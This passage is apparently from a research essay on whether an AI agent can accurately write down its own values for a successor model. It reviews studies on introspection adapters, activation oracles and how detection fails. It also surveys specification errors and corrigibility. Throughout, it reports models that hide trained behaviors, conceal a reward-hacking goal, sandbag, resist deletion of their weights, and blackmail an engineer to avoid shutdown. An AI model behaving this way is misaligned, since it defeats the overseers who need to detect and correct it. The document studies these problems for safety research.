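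Let *M* be the original model, Δᵢ the adapter that implants behavior *i*, and *A* the introspection adapter. Let *x* be a general question about the model's tendencies and *y* a correct description of the implanted behavior. Training adjusts *A* to minimize

*L*(*A*) = −𝔼[ log *p*(*y* | *x*; *M* ⊕ Δᵢ ⊕ *A*) ],

where ⊕ means attaching an adapter and 𝔼 is the average over models and questions. In words, training makes the correct description as probable as possible in each altered model, and changes nothing except *A*. Since *A* is the same for every model, it can't simply contain the answer. It has to get the network to express whatever Δᵢ has changed.

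An adapter trained this way often invents behaviors, partly because it has only seen correct descriptions. Shenoy and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which the adapter wrote reports about models they had held back and another model scored each report from 1 to 10 for accuracy. They paired reports that scored at least 7 with reports on the same behavior that scored at least two points lower, and trained the adapter to prefer the better one. Some pairs instead combined the true description with a description of an unrelated behavior. This training made the reports more accurate, although the adapter still invented many behaviors.

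The main test was AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviors, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests, and not to disclose them. An AI investigator questioned each model with the help of a tool, then made ten guesses about its hidden behavior. With the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool, which uses only the model's written output, and 44% for the best of the earlier tools that use the network's internals. The adapter's lead over the next-best tool is modest, and the 59% overstates how well a model with the adapter can describe itself, because an outside investigator made the guesses and had ten tries.

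The adapter seems to draw on something already in the network. In Qwen3-14B, an adapter with a single column in a single layer did 69% as well as the full one. With full adapters, accuracy on behaviors similar to the training set rose from 38% in a model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77% in the one with 14 billion, though size made no difference to the models' unaided reports. Larger models may therefore contain more usable information about themselves than appears in their ordinary answers.

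### A goal the model never named, and habits it already had

Two less prominent results from the same study matter more for a specification than the AuditBench score.

Other researchers had trained one model to exploit flaws in a *reward model*, the program that scores a model's answers during training. This gave it 52 separate behaviors, all aimed at getting high scores, and the researchers also trained it to conceal that goal. Over 100 questions, the model admitted 16 of the behaviors with the introspection adapter, compared with 2 without it, but it never said that it was trying to get high scores.

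A successor that learned those 16 behaviors would lack the other 36. It would also have no guidance in a situation that none of the 16 covers, where the original would look for whatever the reward model scores highly. An agent could describe itself this way accurately and still leave out its most important value. The adapter's training may be partly responsible, because every model in it had a single behavior to report and no example required identifying the goal behind several behaviors.

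Shenoy and colleagues also tested whether a model reports behaviors it had before they trained the adapter. The two behaviors were giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and faking solutions to impossible programming problems. When the researchers added these behaviors to a model after training the adapter, it reported them in 22% and 26% of its answers. When the model had the behaviors from the start, and the researchers trained an adapter on altered versions of that model, the rates fell to 8% and 10%.

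Even 8% is surprising, because the behavior was present in every training example and was never the right answer. Without an adapter, the rate was zero. But an agent that writes down its values mostly needs to report values it has had all along. Even these "old" behaviors came from separate fine-tuning of a finished model, so the 8% to 10% may overstate how often ordinary values would be reported. When the researchers attached an adapter to the original Llama model, the model reported many behaviors that came from the adapter's training set and weren't its own.

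A company could solve part of this problem by comparing the finished model with an earlier version, such as the network before reinforcement learning. The changes between the two would then include some of the model's older habits. They wouldn't include anything the network had already learned from text, and they would be much larger than the changes the adapters usually read. Goel and colleagues' adapters worked on models whose weights had all changed, but on Qwen3-4B they handled these changes less well than small ones.

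### How much one report is worth

Because the adapters invent behaviors, a report is informative only to the extent that models with the behavior report it more often than models without it. Shenoy and colleagues measured this for *sandbagging*, in which a model hides an ability by doing badly on purpose. They attached the adapter to two models that the UK AI Security Institute had trained to sandbag. Ten earlier methods had failed to detect the sandbagging reliably. With the adapter, the two models reported some kind of sandbagging in 33.0% of their answers, compared with 15.8% for models with other hidden behaviors.

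Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model sandbags. It asks one question, and the model reports that it does. By Bayes' rule, the probability is now

(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) = 0.0330 / 0.1752 ≈ 0.19.

Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be sandbagging. Of those, 33 would report it, but 142 of the 900 that weren't sandbagging would also report that they were. After such a report, the odds are still more than four to one that the model isn't sandbagging. Without a report, the probability that it is sandbagging falls only from 10% to about 8%.

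Asking a model a hundred questions may not reveal whether it sandbags. If every innocent model claimed to sandbag in exactly 15.8% of its answers, 33 such claims in a hundred would be almost conclusive. But 15.8% is an average, and some innocent models may make the claim a third of the time, however many questions they are asked. The researchers had few models for comparison and none that were harmless. They also warn that the two sandbaggers may share irrelevant features with the models used to train the adapter. The details of the reports were mostly wrong too. A typical report described a model that would fail questions about current events unless it received a password, a pattern that came from the adapter's training set.

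A single report is too weak to put in a specification but can still be a useful lead. If 19% of reports are true, a company would have to follow up about five to find a true one, which is worth doing if each test takes little work.

### Side effects that nobody planned

The researchers in these experiments had again chosen every behavior in advance. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (August 2026), Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues studied unplanned side effects of fine-tuning. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned versions of two open models from Hugging Face, a site where people share models they have trained for their own purposes. They then sent each version 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks.

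A judge scored how far the model complied, from 1 to 5. If *e*(*M*) is the average score of model *M* in a category, the change caused by fine-tuning is

Δ*e* = *e*(fine-tuned model) − *e*(original model).

A positive number means the model became more willing to help with such requests. These measured changes served as the correct answers for training, so nobody had to know in advance what the fine-tuning would do.

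The researchers also redesigned the adapter. At each layer, an ordinary introspection adapter works from the layer's input. Their *delta-aware* version receives two things separately, the original layer's output *h* and the amount Δ*h* that fine-tuning adds to it. It contributes

*B* [ *A*₁ *N*(*h*) ; *A*₂ *N*(Δ*h*) ],

where *N* rescales its input, the semicolon joins two lists of numbers into one, and *A*₁, *A*₂ and *B* are matrices that training adjusts. This lets the adapter distinguish what the fine-tuning changed from what was there before.

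The table gives average scores, in percent, for saying whether a model had become safer or riskier and by how much. It includes a probe of the network's activity for comparison.

| What was new in the test | Asking the model directly | Always giving the most common answer | Probe | Ordinary adapter | Delta-aware adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 12.9 | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Categories | 14.6 | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
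| Both | 14.9 | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Without training, the models described their own changes worse than random guessing, which scores about 25. Both adapters helped a great deal, so models can learn to report changes that nobody implanted. But the probe did nearly as well, and better when only the categories were new, much like the simple classifier that Singh and colleagues used. Unlike the probe, an adapter can also write a paragraph about what changed, and in that test the delta-aware version beat the ordinary one in every setting.

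The last row is the closest to an agent's situation, because a specification has to cover tendencies that nobody has measured in any model. In that row, the delta-aware adapter scored less than eight points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. For Gemma, one of the two models, the adapter identified the direction of the change 51.9% of the time, while the baseline would have scored 51.0%.

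### Decoders that put activity into words

Other tools read a network's internal activity, or *activations*, while it processes a particular text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about activations recorded from another model, which replace certain words in the prompt. The training questions have known answers, such as what came just before or after in the text the other model was processing.

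Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed the need for known answers. One model describes an activation *h* in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. As *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains, reinforcement learning trains the two together to make the rebuilt version *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*, or in symbols to minimize

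‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

A description that omitted something important would make this error larger. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI investigators with this tool did better than those without it at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model, sometimes without access to its training data. But a small reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description, because the two models could end up using wording that is good for rebuilding activations but misleading to a person.

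Decoders might help show which of the two reasons for checking before a deletion a model acts on. While the model decides about the woman's letters, a decoder could show whether it is representing "the only copy" or "something she would want back". But someone has to think of the letters case first, because activations mostly reflect what the network is doing at the time. The main reason to try to read the weights, despite the difficulty, is that they hold every disposition at once, including the dormant ones.

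### A reader with the same blind spots

The case for reading an agent's values from its weights assumes that the values are there, which is hard to dispute, and that a trained reader would report them faithfully. An introspection adapter uses the network to read itself, so anything that keeps the network from mentioning a habit might also affect the adapter.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (Bersia and Gaintseva, 2026) reports that activation oracles were worst at finding a model's secret word when they had been trained on a model with the same secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva trained copies of the small model Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game, in which the model gives hints about a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", without ever saying it. They then trained activation oracles on the original Qwen and on different copies, and had them name the secret words. An oracle trained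 on the original Qwen named the secret word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on a model with a different secret word and 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret word.

A simple classifier could usually find the secret word in the failing oracles' activity, and undoing an oracle's training in some of its middle layers made it more likely to output the word. The oracles had apparently learned not to output it. This may be because "leaf" was in the background of every training example and was never the answer to a question. The old behaviors that introspection adapters reported only 8% to 10% of the time were similar in this respect. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only five words in one small model, and the effect was weaker in copies trained to refuse all questions about the secret.

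The obvious remedy is a separate reader, and the results support this, since the oracle trained on the original model did very well. Several readers with different histories might do even better. When one model hid both "leaf" and "moon", the "leaf" oracle found only "moon" and the "moon" oracle found only "leaf".

But these oracles and the model they read were all copies of Qwen3-8B. Readers often start as copies because the numbers then mean the same thing in both networks. Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, built a separate reader from a copy of Qwen3-14B and temporarily added other copies' weight changes to it. To discourage it from making things up, they also gave it empty and random changes and trained it to answer that there was nothing to report. With a hundred attempts at each change, it produced at least one correct description for 16% of new behaviors and 2% of new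 facts. A more successful reader, *LoRAcles*, takes adapter weights as its input and has set a new record on AuditBench. But it also tends to make things up, and it picks up only the most prominent changes. A reader that starts as a copy also shares every value the original network had, and may be least likely to detect those.

An outside agent that studies behavior is more independent. Swadha and colleagues gave a Claude agent access to two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, the original and one fine-tuned to play a text game about household chores. The agent ran them side by side and wrote instructions based on where they differed. Some fine-tuned versions also had a pointless habit, such as checking their inventory just before the winning move. The agent's instructions included the right habit in 10 of 12 sessions and never included a wrong one.

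For ordinary household skill, however, the agent didn't need to study the fine-tuned model. With feedback on its drafts, it wrote instructions that led to wins in 65% of games when it could study the model and 67% when it couldn't, because a capable writer can guess how to play well. Studying a model is therefore most useful for finding habits that nobody would guess.

### Correct answers for values that nobody implanted

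Training a reader requires correct answers, which nobody has for most values. Developers therefore train it on implanted behaviors and have to hope that its accuracy carries over to other values. The success on AuditBench and Plunkett and colleagues' similar result for preferences are encouraging. But implanted behaviors tend to be conspicuous, and bringing up tidal pools in every conversation is easier to describe than being a little too gentle with proud people.

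More varied training helps only up to a point. When Shenoy and colleagues increased the number of behavior categories from one to seven, Qwen3-14B's accuracy on similar behaviors rose from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, its accuracy rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then stopped improving.

The best reply to this objection is to measure behavior, as Yoshida and colleagues did. This provides correct answers for values that arose by accident, but someone still has to decide what to measure, and nobody would have included a category for checking before deleting. Training a model on its measured behavior can also change that behavior, which is the fixed-point problem. An adapter mostly avoids this problem because the company can detach it after it produces its report, leaving the model unchanged.

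A developer examining its own model has another advantage, which is access to the training data. This makes the problem easier, according to the post that accompanies Goel and colleagues' paper, *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*. For example, a company could search its raters' scores for signs that the raters preferred gentle criticism.

Checking a description is also easier than producing one. Shenoy and colleagues trained an adapter to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a particular behavior, and it was right more than 90% of the time. An agent could use a similar adapter to check a draft of its specification line by line. This would catch habits the agent wrongly believes it has, but not habits the draft leaves out.

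### From a list of behaviors to values

Even a perfect method of reading a model's weights might produce only a list of its tendencies, and more than one motive may fit that list. For example, a model that softens its criticism of proud people, gives in when users insist, and praises effort before mentioning mistakes may be kind, or it may want high ratings. The list also doesn't show how much honesty the model would give up to be kind or to get high ratings.

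One reply is that the reader doesn't have to name the goal. Someone who sees enough of the listed behaviors can guess what they have in common and test the guess on the model. For example, if the company tells the model that today's raters reward harshness, a model that wants high ratings should turn harsh, while a kind one should mostly stay gentle. Seeing 16 of the 52 reward-seeking behaviors might be enough for an investigator to suspect the goal behind them, even though the model never named it.

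## What an inaccurate self-model does to a written specification

Suppose nobody makes that guess, and the company trains the successor on a document that lists the 16 behaviors the model admitted. The successor may learn those behaviors without acquiring its predecessor's interest in scores. That would be good in this case, but a successor could fail to acquire its predecessor's kindness in the same way.

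A commenter on *Value systematization* compares the values people write down to a map, and their actual values to the territory. Someone who follows the map where it is wrong will probably feel bad, because they still hold their actual values, and that feeling suggests that the map needs correcting. A successor model that learned its values from the written values would not have this feeling unless it also inherited the old values another way, for example by starting from the old model's weights.

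### Kinds of error

A specification can also leave a value out, which is a more obvious error than listing habits without the aim behind them. The document in the opening example leaves out checking for copies, so the successor might delete a bookkeeper's only ledger. Omissions are hard to spot because someone who checks every sentence in the document may find them all true.

A model writing its specification can also invent a value, and even an invention that looks harmless can change what a successor does. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues about what "I" refers to, which in one version was the model's file of weights. The dialogues contained no wishes, plans or value judgments, yet the models became 45 percentage points more likely, on average, to reject a proposal to replace their weights and delete every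 copy. Suppose a model that has never cared about its weights writes "I am my weights" in its specification because AI characters in novels talk that way. People at the company may read this as harmless philosophy, only for the successor to object to deletion. The successor may also pass the idea on, since Hao and Ho found that models trained in this way tended to build a successor as their own continuation.

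A document can list the right values and still get their weights wrong. A model might write that tact and accuracy matter equally, even though it almost always chooses accuracy over tact in its own reviews. A successor that follows the document would then sometimes leave a wrong date uncorrected to spare the author embarrassment.

The document may also leave out the condition under which a value applies. A model that softens its criticism only when people show it their poems might write "I soften my criticism." Without the condition, the successor may also soften its criticism of an engineer's bridge calculations. This error seems especially likely, since Goel and colleagues' adapters never identified a trigger.

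Some of these errors would hardly matter, but others could ruin nearly everything a successor does. Two calculations with made-up numbers help explain the difference.

### Searching many plans with an imperfect document

Suppose the successor considers *n* plans, scores each one by the specification, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Each plan also has an operative score, which is how good it is by the old model's operative values. Let both kinds of score have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let them be jointly normal with correlation *r*. (Roughly, each follows a bell curve, and the errors that separate them do too.) A plan with a stated score of *s* then has an operative score of *rs* on average. If *m*ₙ is the average highest score among *n* plans, the successor's choice has an average operative score of

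*r* × *m*ₙ.

Perfect self-knowledge would make *r* equal to 1.

| Plans considered | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.5 | *r* = 0.5, plus a rare large error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 plans and *r* = 0.5, the successor gets about 1.6 standard deviations instead of 3.2. The loss is (1 − *r*)*m*ₙ, so it grows as the successor considers more plans, but the successor still does better by considering more.

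This is a mild case of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this case benign. It proves that when the goal and the error are both normally distributed, the true goal keeps rising with the measure, even though the measure becomes almost useless for telling the very best options apart.

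The last column of the table shows a more harmful error, in which the document badly overrates one plan in a thousand. Such a plan beats every ordinary plan on the stated score but is only average by the operative values. The successor has a 1% chance of finding one among 10 plans, a 63% chance among 1,000, and a near certainty among 10,000. As it considers more plans, its results therefore improve at first and then fall to zero, the same as picking a plan at random.

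Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider errors that are independent of the true value and *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than a bell curve would allow. If the tail of the errors is heavy enough compared with that of the true value, selecting for ever higher scores eventually yields no gain in true value. Selection can also cause the true value to fall to its minimum, as in an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi where large errors go together with low true value.

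Nobody has measured whether errors in models' self-descriptions are heavy-tailed. The closest evidence concerns reward models, which are also imperfect specifications of what someone wants. Kwa and colleagues examined two and found scores that looked light-tailed, though they doubt that the errors are independent of the true value. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that the true score eventually fell as the measured score rose, which normally distributed noise alone can't explain.

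A missing condition could easily produce a rare large error. Suppose the document says that nothing irreplaceable should be lost, but omits the condition that someone would want it back. For everyday deletions, the rule nearly always gives the same answer with or without the condition. But a successor that uses the written rule to design a storage service may give the highest score to a plan to secretly keep every file that anyone tries to delete. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this *extremal* Goodhart, in which optimization pushes an agent outside the range where the measure tracked the goal.

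It is tempting to take *r* = 0.5 from the condo experiments, where models' reported weights correlated with their actual weights at about that level. But *r* is a correlation between the scores of plans, which depends on the plans as well as the weights. Suppose a model gives three qualities weights of 3, 2 and 1, but reports 1, 2 and 3. The two sets of weights have a correlation of −1. Yet if the qualities vary independently and by the same amount, the scores correlate at

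(3×1 + 2×2 + 1×3) / (3² + 2² + 1²) = 10/14 ≈ 0.71,

because both sets of weights favor plans that are good in every way.

A small error in an agent's report of its values can reverse the choices of a successor that follows the report. Suppose an agent looking for a flat gives size a weight of 5 and cheapness a weight of 4, but reports 4 and 5. If each extra unit of size reduces cheapness by one unit, a flat of size *x* scores 5*x* − 4*x* = *x* by the actual weights and 4*x* − 5*x* = −*x* by the reported ones. The agent would take the biggest flat, and the successor would take the smallest. A successor that optimizes hard will probably face many choices like this, because it will already have made the improvements that require no trade-off.

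### Dividing a budget with one value missing

In the second calculation, the successor divides a fixed budget among three values with weights of 3, 2 and 1, but the specification leaves out the third. Let *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ be their shares of the budget. Suppose first that the total value is

*V* = 3√*x*₁ + 2√*x*₂ + √*x*₃.

Each value has diminishing returns, but more of one can make up for less of another. The best division is 9/14, 4/14 and 1/14, which gives *V* = √14 ≈ 3.74. A successor that follows the specification chooses 9/13, 4/13 and 0, which gives √13 ≈ 3.61. The omission lowers *V* by about 4%.

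Now suppose that the values multiply instead, with powers in the same ratio of 3 to 2 to 1:

*V* = *x*₁^(1/2) × *x*₂^(1/3) × *x*₃^(1/6).

The third share is zero, so the product is zero. A hospital with excellent surgeons and equipment but no clean water is in roughly the same position.

The successor might follow the specification only partly, though. Suppose it starts with equal shares and moves the budget part of the way towards the division that scores best under the specification. The table gives the result as a percentage of the best possible.

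| How far the successor goes | Values add up | Values multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 92.6% | 91.6% |
| Halfway | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 90% of the way | 99.6% | 86.5% |
| 99% of the way | 97.7% | 60.5% |
| All the way | 96.4% | 0% |

Even when the values multiply together, a successor that goes halfway to the document's optimum does almost perfectly, and most of the damage occurs in the last tenth. The same flawed document could therefore work well for a successor that makes modest changes but be disastrous for one that is better at optimizing.

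Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) find a similar rise and fall in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They model a robot with limited resources whose objective covers only some of the things its owner cares about. In their example, a content recommender optimizes for advertising revenue and engagement quality, while its designers also care about content diversity and community well-being. They prove that, if each value has diminishing returns or rising costs and at least one missing value can fall low enough, optimizing the incomplete objective eventually lowers the owner's overall welfare below any given level.

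This holds even when the values simply add up. The result differs from the 4% because the missing value can fall further. In the sum of square roots, the third value gets nothing at worst. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's robot can keep taking from a missing value to increase the others, much as a factory that dumps its waste in a river does more harm than one that merely spends nothing on the river.

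How much harm an omission does therefore depends on whether other values can make up for the missing one, how low the missing one can fall, and how strongly the successor optimizes. Both calculations are only illustrations, and nobody knows which formula best approximates a language model's values.

### How much of the document the successor learns

The calculations also assume that the successor does what the document asks, but training on a document may have much less effect than that. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of text about a charter for dispatching trading ships. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximizing profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A second version, trained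 with 164 of the examples replaced by ones that favored profit, followed it only 13% of the time. In conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often.

If a company trains the successor on both the specification and some of the old model's real choices, those choices may override a mistake in the specification. But a few bad examples could override an accurate passage just as easily.

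The successor may also learn little from rules it only reads about. In another experiment, the examples demonstrated five of the charter's seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version trained on unrelated text instead of the charter. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gains shrank further when the researchers replaced demonstrations of those two clauses in the charter texts with descriptions. An agent that can describe one of its values should therefore add examples of acting on it, which is easiest for values that show up often in its record.

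### Testing the draft

An agent that knows its self-model is unreliable, and wants its successor to share its values, can take precautions. The easiest is to test its draft specification against its own choices. The agent gives the draft to another model, asks that model to decide a few hundred cases using only the draft, and compares the answers with its own decisions in the same cases. A copy of the agent would be a poor choice for this test, because it might fill gaps in the draft with habits it shares with the agent.

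*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a related test of specifications that companies already use. The researchers wrote cases in which two principles conflict and gave them to twelve frontier models. Where the models disagreed, the cause was often a contradiction or an ambiguous passage in the specification. Such cases would be particularly good at exposing where a specification gives its principles the wrong weights.

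But testing catches errors only in the cases the agent thinks to try. All 8,192 original ship examples fitted both the charter and the profit motive, so a draft that named the wrong one would have passed a test on any of them. Testing also works only if the agent makes the same choices in a test as in real use, and models don't always do that when they recognize a test.

### Writing down the uncertainty

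The agent could also tell the successor how far to trust the document. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who writes an objective for a robot that will travel over grass and dirt. She never thinks of lava, so her objective doesn't penalize it. A robot that takes the objective literally may drive into lava.

Their robot instead treats what Alice wrote as evidence about what she wants. Let *w̃* be the weights she wrote down and *w* a candidate for the weights she really has in mind. Let *φ̃* describe the behavior that *w̃* produces in the surroundings she was thinking of. Then

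*P*(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ *P*(*w*) exp(β *w*·*φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*),

where β measures how good Alice is at writing objectives, and *Z*(*w*) corrects for candidates that would give almost any behavior a high score. In words, a candidate is likely if Alice's objective works well by that candidate's standards in the places she considered. None of those places had lava, so a candidate that hates lava fits as well as one that is indifferent to it. A cautious robot therefore goes around.

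A specification could include the same kind of information. Next to the rule about deleting files, the author could note that, in every case it examined, people wanted the files that had no copy. The successor would then recognize the woman's letters from her ex-husband as a new kind of case and know to ask her rather than apply the rule.

The author could also give more than one account of the same value. A commenter on *Value systematization* describes an agent that can't inspect one of its values directly and can only guess at it. It may think it cares about one gear in a machine, until someone asks what it would want if a different gear moved the piston. Such an agent could list both possibilities, that it values the gear or that it values the piston's movement, with a probability for each.

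Stating uncertainty recovers less of the loss than one might hope. In the first calculation, a successor that knows *r* is 0.5 will expect only half of each plan's stated score, but halving every score leaves the plans in the same order, so it picks the same plan and still gets 1.6. The information helps when the document is more reliable for some plans than for others. A familiar plan with a stated score of 2 and an *r* of 0.9 is worth 1.8 on average, so it beats an unfamiliar plan with a stated score of 3 and an *r* of 0.5, which is worth 1.5. Caution can also keep a successor from getting much done, because in very different surroundings it may meet something like lava every day and stop each time.

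### Leaving the successor open to correction

If the agent can't find its errors, it could build a *corrigible* successor, meaning one that lets others fix those errors later. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) explains why uncertainty could make a system corrigible. Suppose a robot can act, switch itself off, or let a person decide, and its action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. Letting a person decide is worth 6 on average if the person knows which case it is, because they will stop the robot only when the action is bad.

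The result depends on the person as well as the robot, as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) emphasizes. If the person makes the wrong decision 40% of the time, letting them decide is worth

0.6 × 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.4 × 10 = 2,

which is no better than acting. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out another weakness. If the robot could get the same information elsewhere, it might prefer to disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

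A successor that is confident in a mistaken specification has no such reason to defer. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one system in ten has a sign error in its objective. In half of those cases, the system ignores an order to shut down because it calculates that carrying on is better, and it does 50 units of damage. This happens only 5% of the time, but the expected loss of 2.5 is more than the system's maximum possible gain of 2. If the designers hard-wire the system to obey the order, people can get an average gain of 0.9. However, a faulty system may avoid situations in which the order works, if it can.

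The agent could therefore make correctability a separate requirement, so that it doesn't depend on the successor doubting its other values. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) does this by giving deference to people and keeping the off switch available priority over the system's task. It also proves that a corrigible system need not produce good results. The system only has to respond when someone intervenes, and no one can correct an omission until someone notices that a value is missing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that regular correction works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. The people who make the corrections may also not restore the old model's values, since they may prefer others.

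### Taking more time

An agent can also put off writing down its values until it understands them better. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) proves that this is worth doing, on average, for an agent that is unsure how its options will look on closer inspection, as long as the extra reflection has no drawbacks of its own. Suppose an agent values "teaching the successor tact" at 5. On reflection, it sees that this could mean delivering bad news gently, which it values at 8, or keeping bad news to itself, which it values at 2. It can now choose the first instead of accepting an unknown mixture of the two.

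If each round of reflection causes some loss, and the expected gains shrink from round to round, the agent should stop when the next gain would be smaller than the loss. With gains of 4, 2 and 1 and a loss of 1.5 per round, it should reflect twice. Declining to build a successor at all would be the most extreme form of delay.

The theorem measures the gain by the agent's own expectations, and assumes that its present valuations equal what it expects them to be, on average, after reflection. It doesn't guarantee that reflection brings the agent closer to its operative values. A habit that is inactive while the agent thinks about tact for an hour may well stay inactive if the agent thinks for a week. The agent would probably use the extra time better by studying records of its behavior or trying out new cases.

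### Errors the agent doesn't suspect

An agent takes these precautions only if it doubts its self-model. If it believes that it never flatters anyone, it won't look for cases where it does, assign a low probability to that line of the document, or ask for another week. It may carefully check only the values it is unsure of, and so miss the one it has wrong.

A company can require the precautions no matter how confident the agent is. The hard-wired shutdown in Carey's example has this advantage, since it works even if the faulty system doesn't agree that anything is wrong. The company could also have an outsider choose the test cases, so that they don't all depend on the agent's idea of where it might be mistaken. The outsider can still miss cases, but not necessarily the same ones the agent would miss.

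## Whether passing on an idealized self-image helps or harms successors

Some mistakes in a specification would make the successor better. A model that flatters authors, but believes that it doesn't, will write that a good assistant criticizes honestly. If training on that sentence works, the successor will flatter people less than the old model. The old model has written down an *idealized self-image*, a self-description that is better, by its own standards, than its conduct. Models tend to err in this direction when people ask about their behavior, so a specification written by a model would probably contain many such sentences.

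### A description, an aspiration and a mistaken ideal

Consider again the model that scores stories three points higher when it is talking to the author. It could write three different things about this habit:

- An *honest description*: "I add about three points when I'm talking to the author."
- An *aspiration*: "A story should get the same score whoever wrote it. I don't manage this yet."
- A *mistaken ideal*: "I give a story the same score whoever wrote it."

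The successor could learn much the same lesson from the aspiration as from the mistaken ideal, but the company would not. People who read the aspiration know to test the successor for flattery, while those who read the mistaken ideal have no reason to and, if they later catch it flattering authors, may look for the cause in its new training.

The honest description gives the company the most information, but it may be a bad text to train on, because the successor could learn to add three points. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on documents about how often language models exploit flaws in their scoring. The models exploited such flaws more if their documents described this as common and less if the documents described it as rare.

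*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found a similar effect with examples of good and bad conduct. For each of many test questions, the researchers had other models write documents in which an AI faces a similar situation and acts either well or badly. One question was whether an AI would use its self-knowledge to help researchers understand it or to hide parts of its reasoning. Models trained on the good examples behaved better on a range of measures, those trained on the bad ones behaved worse, and the difference lasted through later training. A frank account of the old model's faults could therefore pass those faults on to its successor.

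The company can avoid this by keeping the honest description for its own use and training the successor on the aspiration. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the best-known document of this kind, is an aspiration that sets out what "we want Claude" to be. Joe Carlsmith, who helped write it, said in a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026 that such a document is, at a minimum, a description of the values and behavior that people intend a system to have. But people wrote most of its aspirational content, and they could compare it with tests of how Claude behaves. A model writing about itself could produce many of the same sentences while believing they were already true.

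### Better by whose standard

Leaving out the flattery is a loss when judged by the old model's operative values, because those values include flattering authors. Every idealization does some harm by this standard. The company in the opening example might adopt the standard, since it wanted a successor that behaves like the model people enjoy.

If the old model would disapprove of its scores on reflection, the omission is a gain by that model's own standards. It is probably also a gain for the people affected, although a few beginners might give up writing. The three standards agree more closely about the habit of checking for copies before deleting a file. The model would presumably stand by that habit, and users are better off with it, so a document that leaves it out does harm by all three.

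A calculation with made-up numbers shows how idealization could add up over several generations. Suppose a model flatters 40% of authors but describes the rate as 20%, and training on the description moves the successor halfway from the old conduct to the described conduct. The successor then flatters 30% of authors. If it also reports half its true rate, the next model flatters 22.5%. Let *x*ₙ be the rate in generation *n*, *b* the share of the habit that the document leaves out, and *k* how far training moves the successor towards the document. Then

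*x*ₙ₊₁ = (1 − *kb*) *x*ₙ.

With *b* and *k* both at 0.5, the rate falls by a quarter each time, to about 13% after four successors.

The formula applies to virtues as well as faults. Suppose the old model checks for copies before 80% of deletions but reports 40%, because checking unasked sounds like distrust of the user. By the fourth successor, the rate has fallen to about 25%, and someone has probably lost work that had no other copy. If *k* is zero, so that training on the document has no effect, the models keep flattering 40% of authors while each reports 20%.

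### Whether a written ideal changes conduct

Much of the evidence that *k* is above zero comes from Anthropic's constitution. According to Semafor's *Anthropic's AI 'constitution' shows early promise in regulating models' behavior, researchers say* (2026), researchers divided the 30,000-word document into 205 rules and found that newer models, trained on the constitution, were much less likely to break them than older ones. The newer models still occasionally used fabricated data. Some rules also conflicted, since a model whose operator tells it to lie has to break either the honesty rules or the rules about following operators' instructions.

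This is encouraging, but newer models differ from older ones in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from the document. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the text better. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories in which AI systems behave admirably. In a test where a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, stories alone also reduced misbehavior, although they weren't specifically about blackmail or the other dilemmas in the tests.

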